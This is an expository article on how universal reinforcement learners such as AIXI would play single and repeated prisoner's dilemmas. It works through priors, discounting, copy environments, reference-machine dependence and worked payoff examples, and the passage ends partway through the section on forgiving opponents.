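# How universal reinforcement learners play single and repeated prisoner's dilemmas

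## The agent, the two games and what counts as an answer

A universal reinforcement learner is a mathematical model of an agent that starts with some belief in every environment a computer program could produce, revises those beliefs from experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly. Theorists study it as the limiting case of an agent with unlimited computing power but limited experience.

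The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Whether a universal learner cooperates depends on which environments it finds likely at the start, how much it values later rounds, who the other player is, and how it uses its beliefs to choose an action. These details affect both parts of the popular short answer, which is that the learner can come to cooperate when the game repeats and will defect when the game is played once.

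### One round and many rounds

Each player picks a move, cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's pick. The payoffs, in points, are these:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 for each (R) | 0 for the agent (S), 3 for the other (T) |
| Agent defects | 3 for the agent (T), 0 for the other (S) | 1 for each (P) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting raises the agent's payoff from 2 to 3. If the other player defects, defecting raises it from 0 to 1. Defection is therefore the dominant move, because it earns exactly 1 point more whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

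The argument assumes that the other player's move stays fixed while the agent compares its options. In a single round with simultaneous moves, the agent's choice can't affect the other player's. Over many rounds with the same partner it can, because the partner remembers. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) illustrates this with tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates first and then repeats the agent's last move. Defecting still gives the better result in each individual round, so a learner has to consider at least two rounds together to notice that cooperating earns more. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 20 points, while steady defection earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12.

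Repetition matters for cooperation only if the partner's later moves depend on earlier ones. An agent that meets a new partner every round, and whose partners share no information with each other, is playing the single-round game repeatedly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) states more generally that when an environment splits into independent episodes, an agent that knows the environment can choose its best action by looking only at the current episode.

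### Histories, policies and environments

The modern definitions come from Leike (2016), *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents of this kind. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the action is to cooperate or defect, the observation is the other player's move, and the reward is the agent's payoff from the table.

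The *history* $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$ is the full record of actions and percepts before step $t$. A *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ gives the probability of each next action after every possible history. Tit-for-tat is a policy that uses only the last observation. Grim trigger is a policy that uses the whole history, because it cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever.

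An *environment* $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ gives the probability of each next percept after every history and action. Leike avoids the simplifying assumptions common in reinforcement learning, so an environment may respond to things that happened arbitrarily long ago. It may also contain traps, which are mistakes from which no later action can recover. A single exploratory defection against a grim trigger opponent is such a trap, because it ends cooperation for good.

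### Value, discounting and the horizon

The agent wants reward, and it needs some way to trade reward now against reward later. The usual method is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's worth once for each round of delay. The *value* of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after a given history is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h_{<t}\,\big].$$

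A policy's value is the sum of the rewards from following it from here on, with later rewards counting for less, averaged over everything the environment might do. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only sets the scale, so that 2 points in every round forever has a value of 2. Leike keeps rewards between 0 and 1, and dividing the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 by three puts them in that range without changing which policy is best.

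With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point received ten rounds from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today. The *horizon* is the number of rounds ahead that the agent plans. It can end at a fixed final round $m$. Discounting sets no final round, but Leike defines an effective horizon, the number of rounds after which only a small fraction of the total discount weight remains. If that fraction is 1%, the effective horizon is 44 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 7 rounds at $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent with a horizon of one round cares only about the current payoff, and if its move doesn't affect the other player's move in that round, the dominance argument applies to it in every round.

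An agent made infinitely patient to avoid this choice can end up postponing its reward forever. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example in which $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of unrewarded work entitle an agent to $l$ days of rewarded holiday. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 and rests for 100. An agent with no last day and no discounting can always improve its prospects by working a little longer first, so it works forever and collects nothing. Poland and Hutter point out a different problem with looking a fixed number of rounds ahead. The window shifts with every step, so a sequence of actions that looked best at one step can look bad at the next, and the agent drops it halfway. Geometric discounting avoids both problems but requires choosing a value for $\gamma$.

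### Learning from a mixture of all environments

So far the environment was known. A universal learner does not know it, and puts a *mixture* in its place, the average of all hypotheses weighted by current belief:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the agent's starting belief in environment $\nu$, and the double bar separates the percepts, which the mixture predicts, from the actions, which it takes as inputs. To find the probability of some run of percepts, ask each hypothetical environment how probable it makes that run, and average the answers. After some experience, the current weight of a hypothesis is

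$$w_\nu(h_{<t}) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})},$$

its starting weight multiplied by how much better or worse than the average it predicted what happened.

Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses about its partner, "always cooperates" and "flips a fair coin each round", and gives each probability 1/2. Three cooperative moves in a row have probability 1 under the first and 1/8 under the second, so after seeing them the agent gives the hypotheses probabilities 8/9 and 1/9 and expects cooperation in the next round with probability 17/18. A single defection would then rule out the first hypothesis. AIXI learns the same way on a much larger scale. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the agent as discarding programs once they become inconsistent with the history.

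The agent still needs starting weights for infinitely many environments. AIXI gets them from a formal version of Occam's razor. Fix a universal computer and let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes environment $\nu$. The simplicity prior is

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Each additional bit of program halves the weight, so an opponent that takes ten more bits to describe than tit-for-tat starts with 1/1024 of tit-for-tat's weight. An opponent that reads its moves off a random-looking list of a thousand entries needs a program about as long as the list, so its weight is close to zero. The weights add up to at most 1 because no program the computer accepts is the beginning of another. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* weights programs directly, giving a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the shortest program for an environment $\nu$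 alone contributes $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes $K$ by a bounded number of bits, which is harmless in much of the theory because enough evidence outweighs any fixed factor. But the agent has to receive that evidence first. Leike proves that unlucky or adversarial choices of the prior make AIXI misbehave drastically, in some cases permanently, because the agent never tries the actions that would correct it. The problem is worse in a single round, where the agent moves before it has seen anything from this partner, so the prior determines its move unless it brings in experience from elsewhere.

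### Planning

What remains is to get from predictions to an action. With a last round $m$ and no discounting, AIXI's choice at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\!\!\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}\!\! 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs that would have produced the history so far and would go on to produce the particular future being considered. The rest of the formula works backward through the tree of possible futures, taking the best branch where the agent moves and the average over branches where the environment moves. The order of these steps matters because the agent will see each percept before it chooses again, and a good plan uses that information. Discounting changes the formula only by multiplying each reward by $\gamma$ for every round of delay.

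A two-round game is small enough to solve by hand. In this example, the agent assigns probability 3/4 to its opponent playing tit-for-tat and 1/4 to its opponent always defecting. The agent defects in the second round because no rounds follow it, which leaves only its first move to work out.

- If the agent cooperates, tit-for-tat yields 2 and then 3, a total of 5. The constant defector yields 0 and then 1. The average is 4.
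- If the agent defects, tit-for-tat yields 3 and then 1, a total of 4. The constant defector yields 1 and then 1. The average is 3.5.

So the agent cooperates first and then defects. If it considers the two opponents equally likely, the options tie, and if it considers tit-for-tat less likely, it defects from the start. With a third round, the agent's second move depends on the opponent's first. If the opponent cooperated, the agent knows it faces tit-for-tat and cooperates in round two. Otherwise it defects.

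AIXI's real calculation runs over all programs and is incomputable. However, Leike shows that for any fixed margin $\varepsilon$, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's is limit computable: a program can produce successive guesses that eventually settle on the policy, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled.

### Where the opponent went

None of these formulas mentions a second player. That is how a two-player game becomes a problem for a single agent: the opponent goes into the environment, together with the payoff table. If the opponent follows policy $\sigma$ and $u$ is the agent's payoff function, then

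$$\nu(o_t, r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \begin{cases}\sigma(o_t \mid h_{<t}) & \text{if } r_t = u(a_t, o_t),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The opponent draws a move based on the history, and the payoff table turns the two moves into a reward. The opponent can be complex or change over time. Even an opponent that learns fits the same formula, because it is still a rule from histories to moves. This is an advantage over the more common reinforcement learning methods that work without a predictive model. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that those methods assume a stationary environment, which a partner who is also learning violates.

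The agent's current action $a_t$ does not appear in $\sigma(o_t \mid h_{<t})$. Omitting it lets the formalism represent simultaneous moves, even though the environment always responds after the agent acts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this as withholding the agent's output from the environment until the percept has arrived. Poland and Hutter build the restriction into every hypothesis their agent considers. AIXI has no such restriction. Its prior covers all computable environments, including the copy environment, in which the other player's move always equals the agent's move in the same round. An agent that believed it was in the copy environment would expect 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

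AIXI also does not know that it is playing a game or what the rules are. Hutter discusses this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* for win-or-lose games with alternating moves, such as chess. An agent that knew it faced a perfect opponent would play perfectly by following the minimax rule (choose the move whose worst consequence is least bad), but AIXI has to learn everything from rewards. Hutter expects it to make many illegal moves at first and lose, then to learn which moves are legal, then to lose more slowly, and finally to discover what winning is. His argument is informal, and he proves no bound on how long this learning takes. He also observes that a single game gives its only informative feedback at the end, which is too late to help unless more games follow.

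The agent also does not assume that the opponent plays well. Minimax is the right policy only against a rational adversary, and if the other player makes systematic errors, AIXI should learn and exploit them. In Hutter's words, the environment "is not a second 'player' that tries to optimize his own utility". In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's payoffs therefore matter to AIXI only as evidence of what that player will do. If AIXI cooperates, it does so because cooperating has the higher expected reward under its mixture, not because it aims at fairness, at beating its partner or at an equilibrium.

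### Nash equilibrium and the grain of truth

Game theory nonetheless supplies the usual yardstick for two agents who have finished adapting to each other. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Allowing a margin $\varepsilon$ gives an ε-Nash equilibrium:

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \;\ge\; V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i',$$

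where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. From mutual cooperation either player can gain 1 point by switching. This also shows that the size of the margin matters: with $\varepsilon = 1$, every outcome in the table would qualify.

The repeated game has many equilibria. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium however patient they are, and two grim trigger players are in equilibrium if they are patient enough. A proof that learners reach equilibrium therefore does not establish whether they cooperate. The test for equilibrium also changes one player's policy while holding the other's fixed. Meulemans and colleagues reject this for agents that model themselves as part of the world and treat their own choice as evidence about similar agents.

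Whether learners reach an equilibrium depends on what their priors contain. An agent's prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to what the agent actually faces, including the other players' policies. The weight can be tiny but not zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a weight of zero. For example, a prior that includes only partners who always cooperate and partners who always defect has no grain of truth when the agent meets tit-for-tat.

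When both players learn, each one's policy has to lie inside the other's prior, which is much harder to arrange. Leike gives a small example where this works, an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The class of policies consists of $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ and $\pi_\infty$, where $\pi_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. An agent with any prior over this class does best to cooperate until it is sufficiently convinced that its partner is about to defect, and then to defect forever. This behaviour is itself in the class, so two such agents each have a grain of truth about the other, and they either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, defect forever.

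The property no longer holds if tit-for-tat is added to the class, because the best response to the enlarged class is outside it. Leike considers this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it reasons about. AIXI is an extreme case because it is incomputable but all its hypotheses are computable, so when two AIXI agents play each other, neither agent's hypotheses include the other. Avoiding this problem requires special constructions, chiefly reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the same oracle.

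### What different kinds of support can establish

Direct calculation gives a definite answer for the two-round game above, but only for one prior, one horizon and one pair of possible opponents. Lowering the prior probability that the opponent plays tit-for-tat from 3/4 to 1/4 reverses the opening move. Quite a lot of the disagreement about what "AIXI would do" comes from people assuming different priors, and I would guess this causes more of it than algebra errors do.

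Limit theorems cover far more cases, typically every prior with a grain of truth, but they concern only the long run. Even if a theorem shows that play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, the agents could play anything for the first million rounds. Such a theorem can't be used to predict play in a game that lasts one round. In Leike's small example, convergence is compatible with either permanent cooperation or permanent defection.

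*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that some class of limit-computable strategies has a grain of truth for every computable game, and that the class includes strategies that converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know the game. Earlier impossibility results had cast doubt on whether the assumptions made about such learners could all hold at once. This proof shows that they can, so results about these learners are not vacuous. It does not establish which equilibrium the learners reach, or whether an agent that somebody might build would belong to the class.

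Simulations produce actual sequences of moves, including the early ones, but only for a simplified agent. Poland and Hutter replace the class of all programs with opponents whose next move depends only on what both players did in the previous round. They acknowledge that this class is not truly universal, but expect the simplified agent's behaviour to be a good indication of how a universal learner would behave. How good an indication it is depends on the opponent, because one round of memory is enough to represent tit-for-tat and grim trigger exactly, but not a player who forgives one defection and punishes two in a row.

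## Direct calculation for a single round

Suppose the agent knows the payoff table and believes with probability $p$ that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating earns 2 points with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is $2p$. Defecting earns 3 points with probability $p$ and 1 point otherwise, which comes to $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. The difference is 1 point for every value of $p$. With other payoffs, the expected gain from defecting is

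$$G = p\,(T-R) + (1-p)\,(P-S),$$

which is positive in every prisoner's dilemma because $T$ exceeds $R$ and $P$ exceeds $S$. Poland and Hutter use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and there too $G$ is exactly 1.

Both expected payoffs use the same $p$. A universal learner gets its $p$ from the mixture, so the calculation is valid only if the mixture's prediction of the other player's move ignores the agent's current move. Poland and Hutter's restriction on hypotheses guarantees this. Written as a condition on each hypothesis $\nu$, it is

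$$\nu(o_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = \nu(o_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

If no hypothesis makes a prediction that depends on $a_t$, the mixture's prediction doesn't depend on it either, because the mixture averages those predictions using weights that depend only on past rounds. The agent therefore defects under any prior over such hypotheses and after any history. It doesn't need a grain of truth, because an agent that is badly wrong about the other player still gains 1 point by defecting.

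The result also requires a horizon of one round. Poland and Hutter's simulated agent plans eight rounds ahead, then seven, and so on down to two, then starts again at eight. They leave out a horizon of one because an agent that looks only at the current round can end a run of cooperation.

### A new stranger every round

An agent that plays one round each with a long series of strangers can learn how often people cooperate, but this doesn't help it choose between cooperating and defecting. Suppose 80 of the first 100 strangers cooperated. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to each count before taking the ratio, gives $p = 81/102$, or about 0.79. Cooperating with the next stranger is then worth 1.59 points and defecting 2.59. If only 20 of the 100 had cooperated, the two figures would be 0.41 and 1.41. Defecting is worth one point more in both cases. The information would matter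 if the agent could refuse to play in return for a sure 2 points, because it would then play with the first population and refuse to play with the second.

Poland and Hutter saw this behaviour in simulation. Against a player who moves at random and remembers nothing, their agent always defects after a short time. The delay fits the set-up, since the agent plans several rounds ahead and at first doesn't know the full payoff table or that its opponent has no memory.

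A patient agent also has to learn whether the strangers are unconnected, since they might talk to each other or watch. A cooperative move by the other player is worth 2 points to the agent whichever move the agent makes (2 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 1), while cooperating earns the agent 1 point less than defecting. So a patient agent should cooperate with today's stranger only if this brings about more than half an extra cooperative move from later strangers, after discounting. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent's later moves are fixed. If cooperating today made every later stranger 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate, the discounted total would be 0.45 extra cooperative moves, and defecting would still be better. At 6 percentage points, the total would be 0.54, and cooperating would be better. If the strangers share no information, the total is zero, and an agent that has learned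 this defects however patient it is.

### Environments that respond to the current move

AIXI's hypotheses do not have to satisfy Poland and Hutter's condition. They must be chronological, a weaker condition which means that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent takes later (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). A percept may depend on the action just before it, and in this game it has to, because hypotheses can't represent the payoff table unless the reward depends on the agent's current move. The independence condition therefore applies only to the part of the percept that reports the other player's move. A designer can impose the condition only after identifying that part, and AIXI's definition does not identify it.

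Without the condition, the agent needs two probabilities. Let $p_C$ be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and $p_D$ the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth $2p_C$ and defecting is worth $1 + 2p_D$, so the agent cooperates when

$$p_C - p_D > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The copy environment, in which the two moves always match, has the largest possible difference, $p_C - p_D = 1$. Suppose the agent gives it probability $s$ and gives the remaining $1-s$ to hypotheses that satisfy the independence condition, under which the other player cooperates with probability $p$. In the copy environment, cooperating gains $R - P$ over defecting. Under the other hypotheses it loses $G$. The agent cooperates when

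$$s\,(R-P) > (1-s)\,G.$$

Here $R-P$ and $G$ both equal 1, so the agent cooperates when $s$ is above 1/2. With $p = 1/2$, the numbers for two levels of belief are:

| Belief $s$ in the copy environment | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 | Defect |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 | Cooperate |

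A different $p$ would change both values in a row by the same amount, so the agent's choice would stay the same. The threshold depends on the payoffs. With Poland and Hutter's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it falls to 1/3, so an agent with $s = 0.4$ cooperates in their game and defects in this one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are common in the literature on repeated games, $G$ is $1 + p$ and the threshold is $(1+p)/(3+p)$. In that game, the agent's move can depend on what it has learned about ordinary opponents. At $s = 0.4$, it cooperates only if it expects them to cooperate less than a third of the time.

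A universal prior also contains the opposite environment, in which the other player always does what the agent doesn't. Belief in this environment favors defection. If it has weight $c$ and everything else is as before, then $p_C - p_D = s - c$. This is a serious obstacle to cooperation, because a program that inverts a move should not need to be much longer than one that copies it. Even an agent that believed only in these two environments would defect if the opposite one had more than a third of the copy environment's weight. I don't know of any calculation of these weights for a particular universal computer.

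Experience with strangers corrects only some of these beliefs. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but in general not the value of actions it doesn't take. An agent that has always defected against strangers has good evidence about $p_D$ and only indirect evidence about $p_C$. If more than half of the strangers cooperate with it anyway, that is enough to show that defecting is better over a one-round horizon, because defecting is then worth more than 2 points and cooperating is worth at most 2, whatever $p_C$ is.

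An agent that has always cooperated is less able to correct its beliefs about what happens when it defects. Suppose 80% of strangers cooperate whatever the agent does, but the agent is convinced that they cooperate 80% of the time if it cooperates and never if it defects. It expects 1.6 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it keeps cooperating and never sees the evidence that would correct this belief. Priors can also block exploration this way in repeated play. A belief that strangers always copy the agent's move is easier to correct, because the first stranger who makes a different move refutes it.

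### Two learners who each believe in copying

Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which the belief in copying persists. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the payoffs used here. Both have $\gamma = 0$, so they plan each round as a single-round game, but they keep updating their beliefs between rounds. They are also decoupled: each holds beliefs only about its environment and does not treat its own choice as evidence about that environment. Each gives the copy environment a starting weight of $\alpha$ and divides the remaining $1-\alpha$ among ordinary opponents with fixed deterministic policies.

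The agents are identical, deterministic and have the same prior, so they make the same move in every round. The copy environment predicts each of these matches with certainty, while the ordinary opponents who would have moved differently drop out. Let $m$ be the fraction of the ordinary opponents' starting weight that belongs to opponents who would have made all the moves seen so far. The agent's current belief in copying is then

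$$s = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m},$$

and $s$ is above 1/2 exactly when $\alpha > m/(1+m)$, which is the form in which Meulemans and colleagues state the condition. Before the first move $m = 1$, and the threshold for $\alpha$ is 1/2. Each round of mutual defection can lower it.

For example, suppose a fifth of the ordinary weight belongs to opponents who defect forever against a defector, and each round of mutual defection eliminates half of the remaining weight. Let $\alpha = 0.3$.

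- Before round one, $m = 1$ and $s = 0.3$, so both agents defect.
- Before round two, $m = 0.6$ and $s$ is about 0.42, so both defect again.
- Before round three, $m = 0.4$ and $s$ is about 0.52, so both cooperate.

This run of mutual defections leads the agents to cooperate, and they do so in every later round because each further match can only strengthen their belief in copying. If $\alpha$ were 0.15, they would defect forever, because $m$ never falls below 0.2 during mutual defection and so the threshold never falls below 1/6.

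Meulemans and colleagues call the belief behind this cooperation "causally incorrect" because each agent thinks its move causes the other's, when both moves come from separate runs of the same program. If one agent alone had defected in round three, it would have earned 3 points, and that result would have refuted the copy environment. The agents never get this evidence because neither ever defects alone.

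This example shows that a decoupled learner can cooperate even when it plans only one round ahead. But it gives little reason to expect such learners to cooperate in general, because the two agents must be identical and $\alpha$ must be large enough. Meulemans and colleagues concede that a large $\alpha$ is hard to justify for a decoupled agent, since the copy environment is an ad hoc addition to its hypotheses. They find it easier to justify for agents that treat their own choice as evidence about a similar player, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of one program play each other.

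### The first move depends on the reference machine

In a one-round game, the agent has no record of matched moves to learn from, so its belief in copying comes entirely from its prior. AIXI's prior depends on the reference machine, the universal computer used to measure the length of programs.

The problem goes beyond the weight of the copy environment, because AIXI starts out not knowing that it is playing a game. Its first output is therefore the same in the prisoner's dilemma as in any other task with the same possible outputs and horizon. If the experimenter connects output 0 to "defect" and output 1 to "cooperate", the agent may defect, but swapping the connections would turn the same output into cooperation.

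A small change to the reference machine can also reverse the output. Leike and Hutter prove that mixing any environment in their class into a universal mixture gives another universal mixture, provided the original keeps some positive weight. For example, take any universal computer and build a second one that reads three extra bits at the start of each program. If the bits are 111, it runs the rest of the program as the first computer would. Otherwise, it runs the copy environment with the payoff table above. This gives the copy environment a weight of 7/8 and the original mixture a weight of 1/8. If every environment's rewards are between 0 and 3, defecting can beat cooperating by at most 3 points in the original mixture. The advantage of cooperating in the new mixture is therefore at least $7/8 \times 1 - 1/8 \times 3 = 1/2$ point, so the agent cooperates. Replacing the copy environment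 with an opponent who always defects makes the agent defect by the same margin. Both new computers can run every program that the original can, with three bits added to each program.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes the agent indifferent between its actions. For a single round with two actions, they add one bit to the start of each program. If the bit is 1, the program receives the opposite of the agent's move. Every program appears in both versions with equal weight, so the agent expects the same rewards from either move, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. They call the resulting universal machine unnatural because its shortest program has to be longer than the agent's lifetime. That objection is strong for a lifetime of a million rounds but weak for a single round, where it concerns only one bit. For any finite lifetime and any policy, there is also a universal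 prior that makes that policy's moves the only optimal ones. In a single round, some universal priors therefore make cooperation the only optimal move, and others do the same for defection.

Pure prediction suffers less from this problem. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses a predictor that uses the same kind of simplicity prior and has seen only zeros. On a natural machine, a string of all zeros is simpler than one that switches from zeros to ones. On a machine that the paper calls "gruesome", the switching string is simpler. With enough data, the predictions from the two machines converge, but AIXI has no such guarantee, even in the long run.

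A principled choice of machine would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and failed because the ranking he was looking for does not exist. They also consider requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but then the standard machine must be chosen in a principled way too. The requirement would also probably not rule out the computer with the three-bit header, which meets it easily if the standard is the computer it was built from.

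### Describing the game to the agent

Most people who ask what AIXI would do in a prisoner's dilemma assume it knows what game it is playing. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes two ways to give a universal learner background knowledge $y$. One is to supply $y$ as an extra input to the reference machine, so that the weight of an environment $\nu$ depends on $K(\nu \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ given $y$. The other is to put $y$ at the start of the agent's history, as if the agent had already observed it. The treatise considers the two nearly equivalent in theory, but recommends the first when $y$ is a partial hypothesis that one knows or strongly suspects to be correct. The rules of a game are a hypothesis of this kind.

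When the agent receives the rules as an extra input, programs that use the stated payoff table become short, so its first move can now be a response to the prisoner's dilemma. That move depends on what else the description contains. Suppose the shortest program for a copying opponent is $k$ bits longer than the shortest program for an independent one, and ignore all other programs. Then $s = 1/(1+2^k)$. If the description says the players choose in separate rooms, the copying program might be three bits longer ($k = 3$), which gives $s = 1/9$, and the agent defects. If it says the other player runs the agent's own program, the copying program might be one bit shorter ($k = -1$), which gives $s = 2/3$, and the agent cooperates. These bit counts are illustrative, and the real ones would again depend on the machine.

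Such a description changes how much weight the agent gives each environment but rules none out, because a program can ignore the extra input. An agent told that the moves are independent still gives some weight to the copy environment. To exclude that environment completely, the designer has to remove it from the class, as Poland and Hutter do. The dominance argument then applies in full, but the agent is no longer universal in AIXI's sense.

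If the description comes as part of the history, the agent also needs a reason to believe it, because a text about a game is just a string of symbols to an agent that has never seen such a text turn out to be true. A long and varied history can supply that reason, and it also reduces the influence of the reference machine. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) argues that a predictor that takes all of our scientific knowledge into account is less sensitive to the choice among reasonable machines. For an agent with that much experience, the single round is one more move in a long history. If that history shows that people in other rooms choose without regard to what the agent is doing at that moment, it will assign a low probability to copying and will defect. If the history instead consists of rounds against its own duplicate, in which the two moves always matched, the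 same learning rule can lead it to cooperate.

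## Direct calculation for repeated play against a fixed opponent

In a single round, the agent expects 1 point less from cooperating than from defecting, unless it believes that the other player's move depends on its own. When the game repeats, cooperating now can lead the opponent to cooperate later, and each cooperative move gained this way is worth 2 points before discounting. The agent therefore needs beliefs about how the opponent responds. Each opponent in this section is fixed, meaning that it never changes its policy, though the policy may respond to anything in the history. The agent knows the payoff table and assumes that moves within a round are independent.

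### How patient the agent has to be

Suppose the agent knows that it faces tit-for-tat. Cooperating in one round makes the opponent cooperate in the next and doesn't affect its later moves. The agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains $2\gamma$ from the opponent's cooperation, so it cooperates in every round if $\gamma$ is above 1/2 and defects in every round if $\gamma$ is below 1/2. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1/2, all policies earn the same.

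Against a known grim trigger player, one defection costs the agent all later cooperation. After it, the agent can do no better than defect forever, so steady cooperation is best when

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, when } \gamma \ge \tfrac12 .$$

These are discounted totals without the scaling factor $(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ they are 20 points for cooperating and 12 for defecting, and at $\gamma = 0.4$ they are 3.33 and 3.67. Waiting to defect later doesn't help a patient agent, because it faces the same comparison in every round. Two sets of lecture notes from Northwestern University, *Repeated Strategic Game* and *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive the same threshold for two grim trigger players to be in Nash equilibrium. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives it for two tit-for-tat players.

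The thresholds for cooperating with grim trigger and tit-for-tat are equal only for some payoffs. Against grim trigger, $\gamma$ must be at least $(T-R)/(T-P)$. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after the agent does, so the agent can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. For steady cooperation to be at least as good as alternating, $\gamma$ must also be at least $(T-R)/(R-S)$. With the common payoffs $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, the thresholds are 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat. At $\gamma = 0.6$, steady cooperation earns a discounted total of 7.5 points against either opponent, but alternating earns about 7.8 against tit-for-tat. The agent therefore exploits tit-for-tat and cooperates with grim trigger.

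### One mistake against grim trigger

Now suppose the agent is unsure who it faces. It gives probability $p$ to grim trigger and $1-p$ to a player who always defects. The opponent's first move will reveal which it is, but the agent has to make its own first move at the same time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, and with the best possible play from round two onward, the totals are:

| Agent's first move | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection |
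|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 20 | 9 |
| Defect | 12 | 10 |

Cooperating is worth $9 + 11p$ on average and defecting $10 + 2p$. For a general discount factor, cooperating first is better when

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma},$$

which is about 0.11 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With $p = 0.2$, cooperating is worth 11.2 and defecting 10.4, so the agent cooperates, and if the opponent turns out to be grim trigger, they cooperate forever. With $p = 0.05$, cooperating is worth 9.55 and defecting 10.1, so the agent defects.

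If the opponent in this second case really is grim trigger, the agent sees it cooperate in round one, and its belief in grim trigger rises from 0.05 to 1. This knowledge comes too late to help, because the agent's own defection in the same round has already triggered permanent punishment. The agent will collect 12 points when 20 were available. It made no error of reasoning, since defecting had the higher expected total given its prior.

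Under a simplicity prior, $p$ depends on the lengths of programs. If the only hypotheses are constant defection and grim trigger, and the shortest program for constant defection is $k$ bits shorter than the one for grim trigger, then $p = 1/(1+2^k)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent cooperates when $k = 2$, is indifferent when $k = 3$, and defects when $k = 4$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it still cooperates when $k = 6$. Patience can thus make up for an unfavourable prior, but a horizon ten times as long offsets only a little over three more bits.

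### Opponents who forgive

Now suppose the opponent in the same example plays tit-for-tat instead of grim trigger. If the agent defects in round one and cooperates from then on, it earns 3 points in the first round, 0 in the second, when tit-for-tat retaliates, and 2 in every later round. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this comes to $3 + 0 + 0.81 \times 20 = 19.2$ points, only 0.8 less than cooperating from the start. Against grim trigger, defecting first reduced the total by 8 points.

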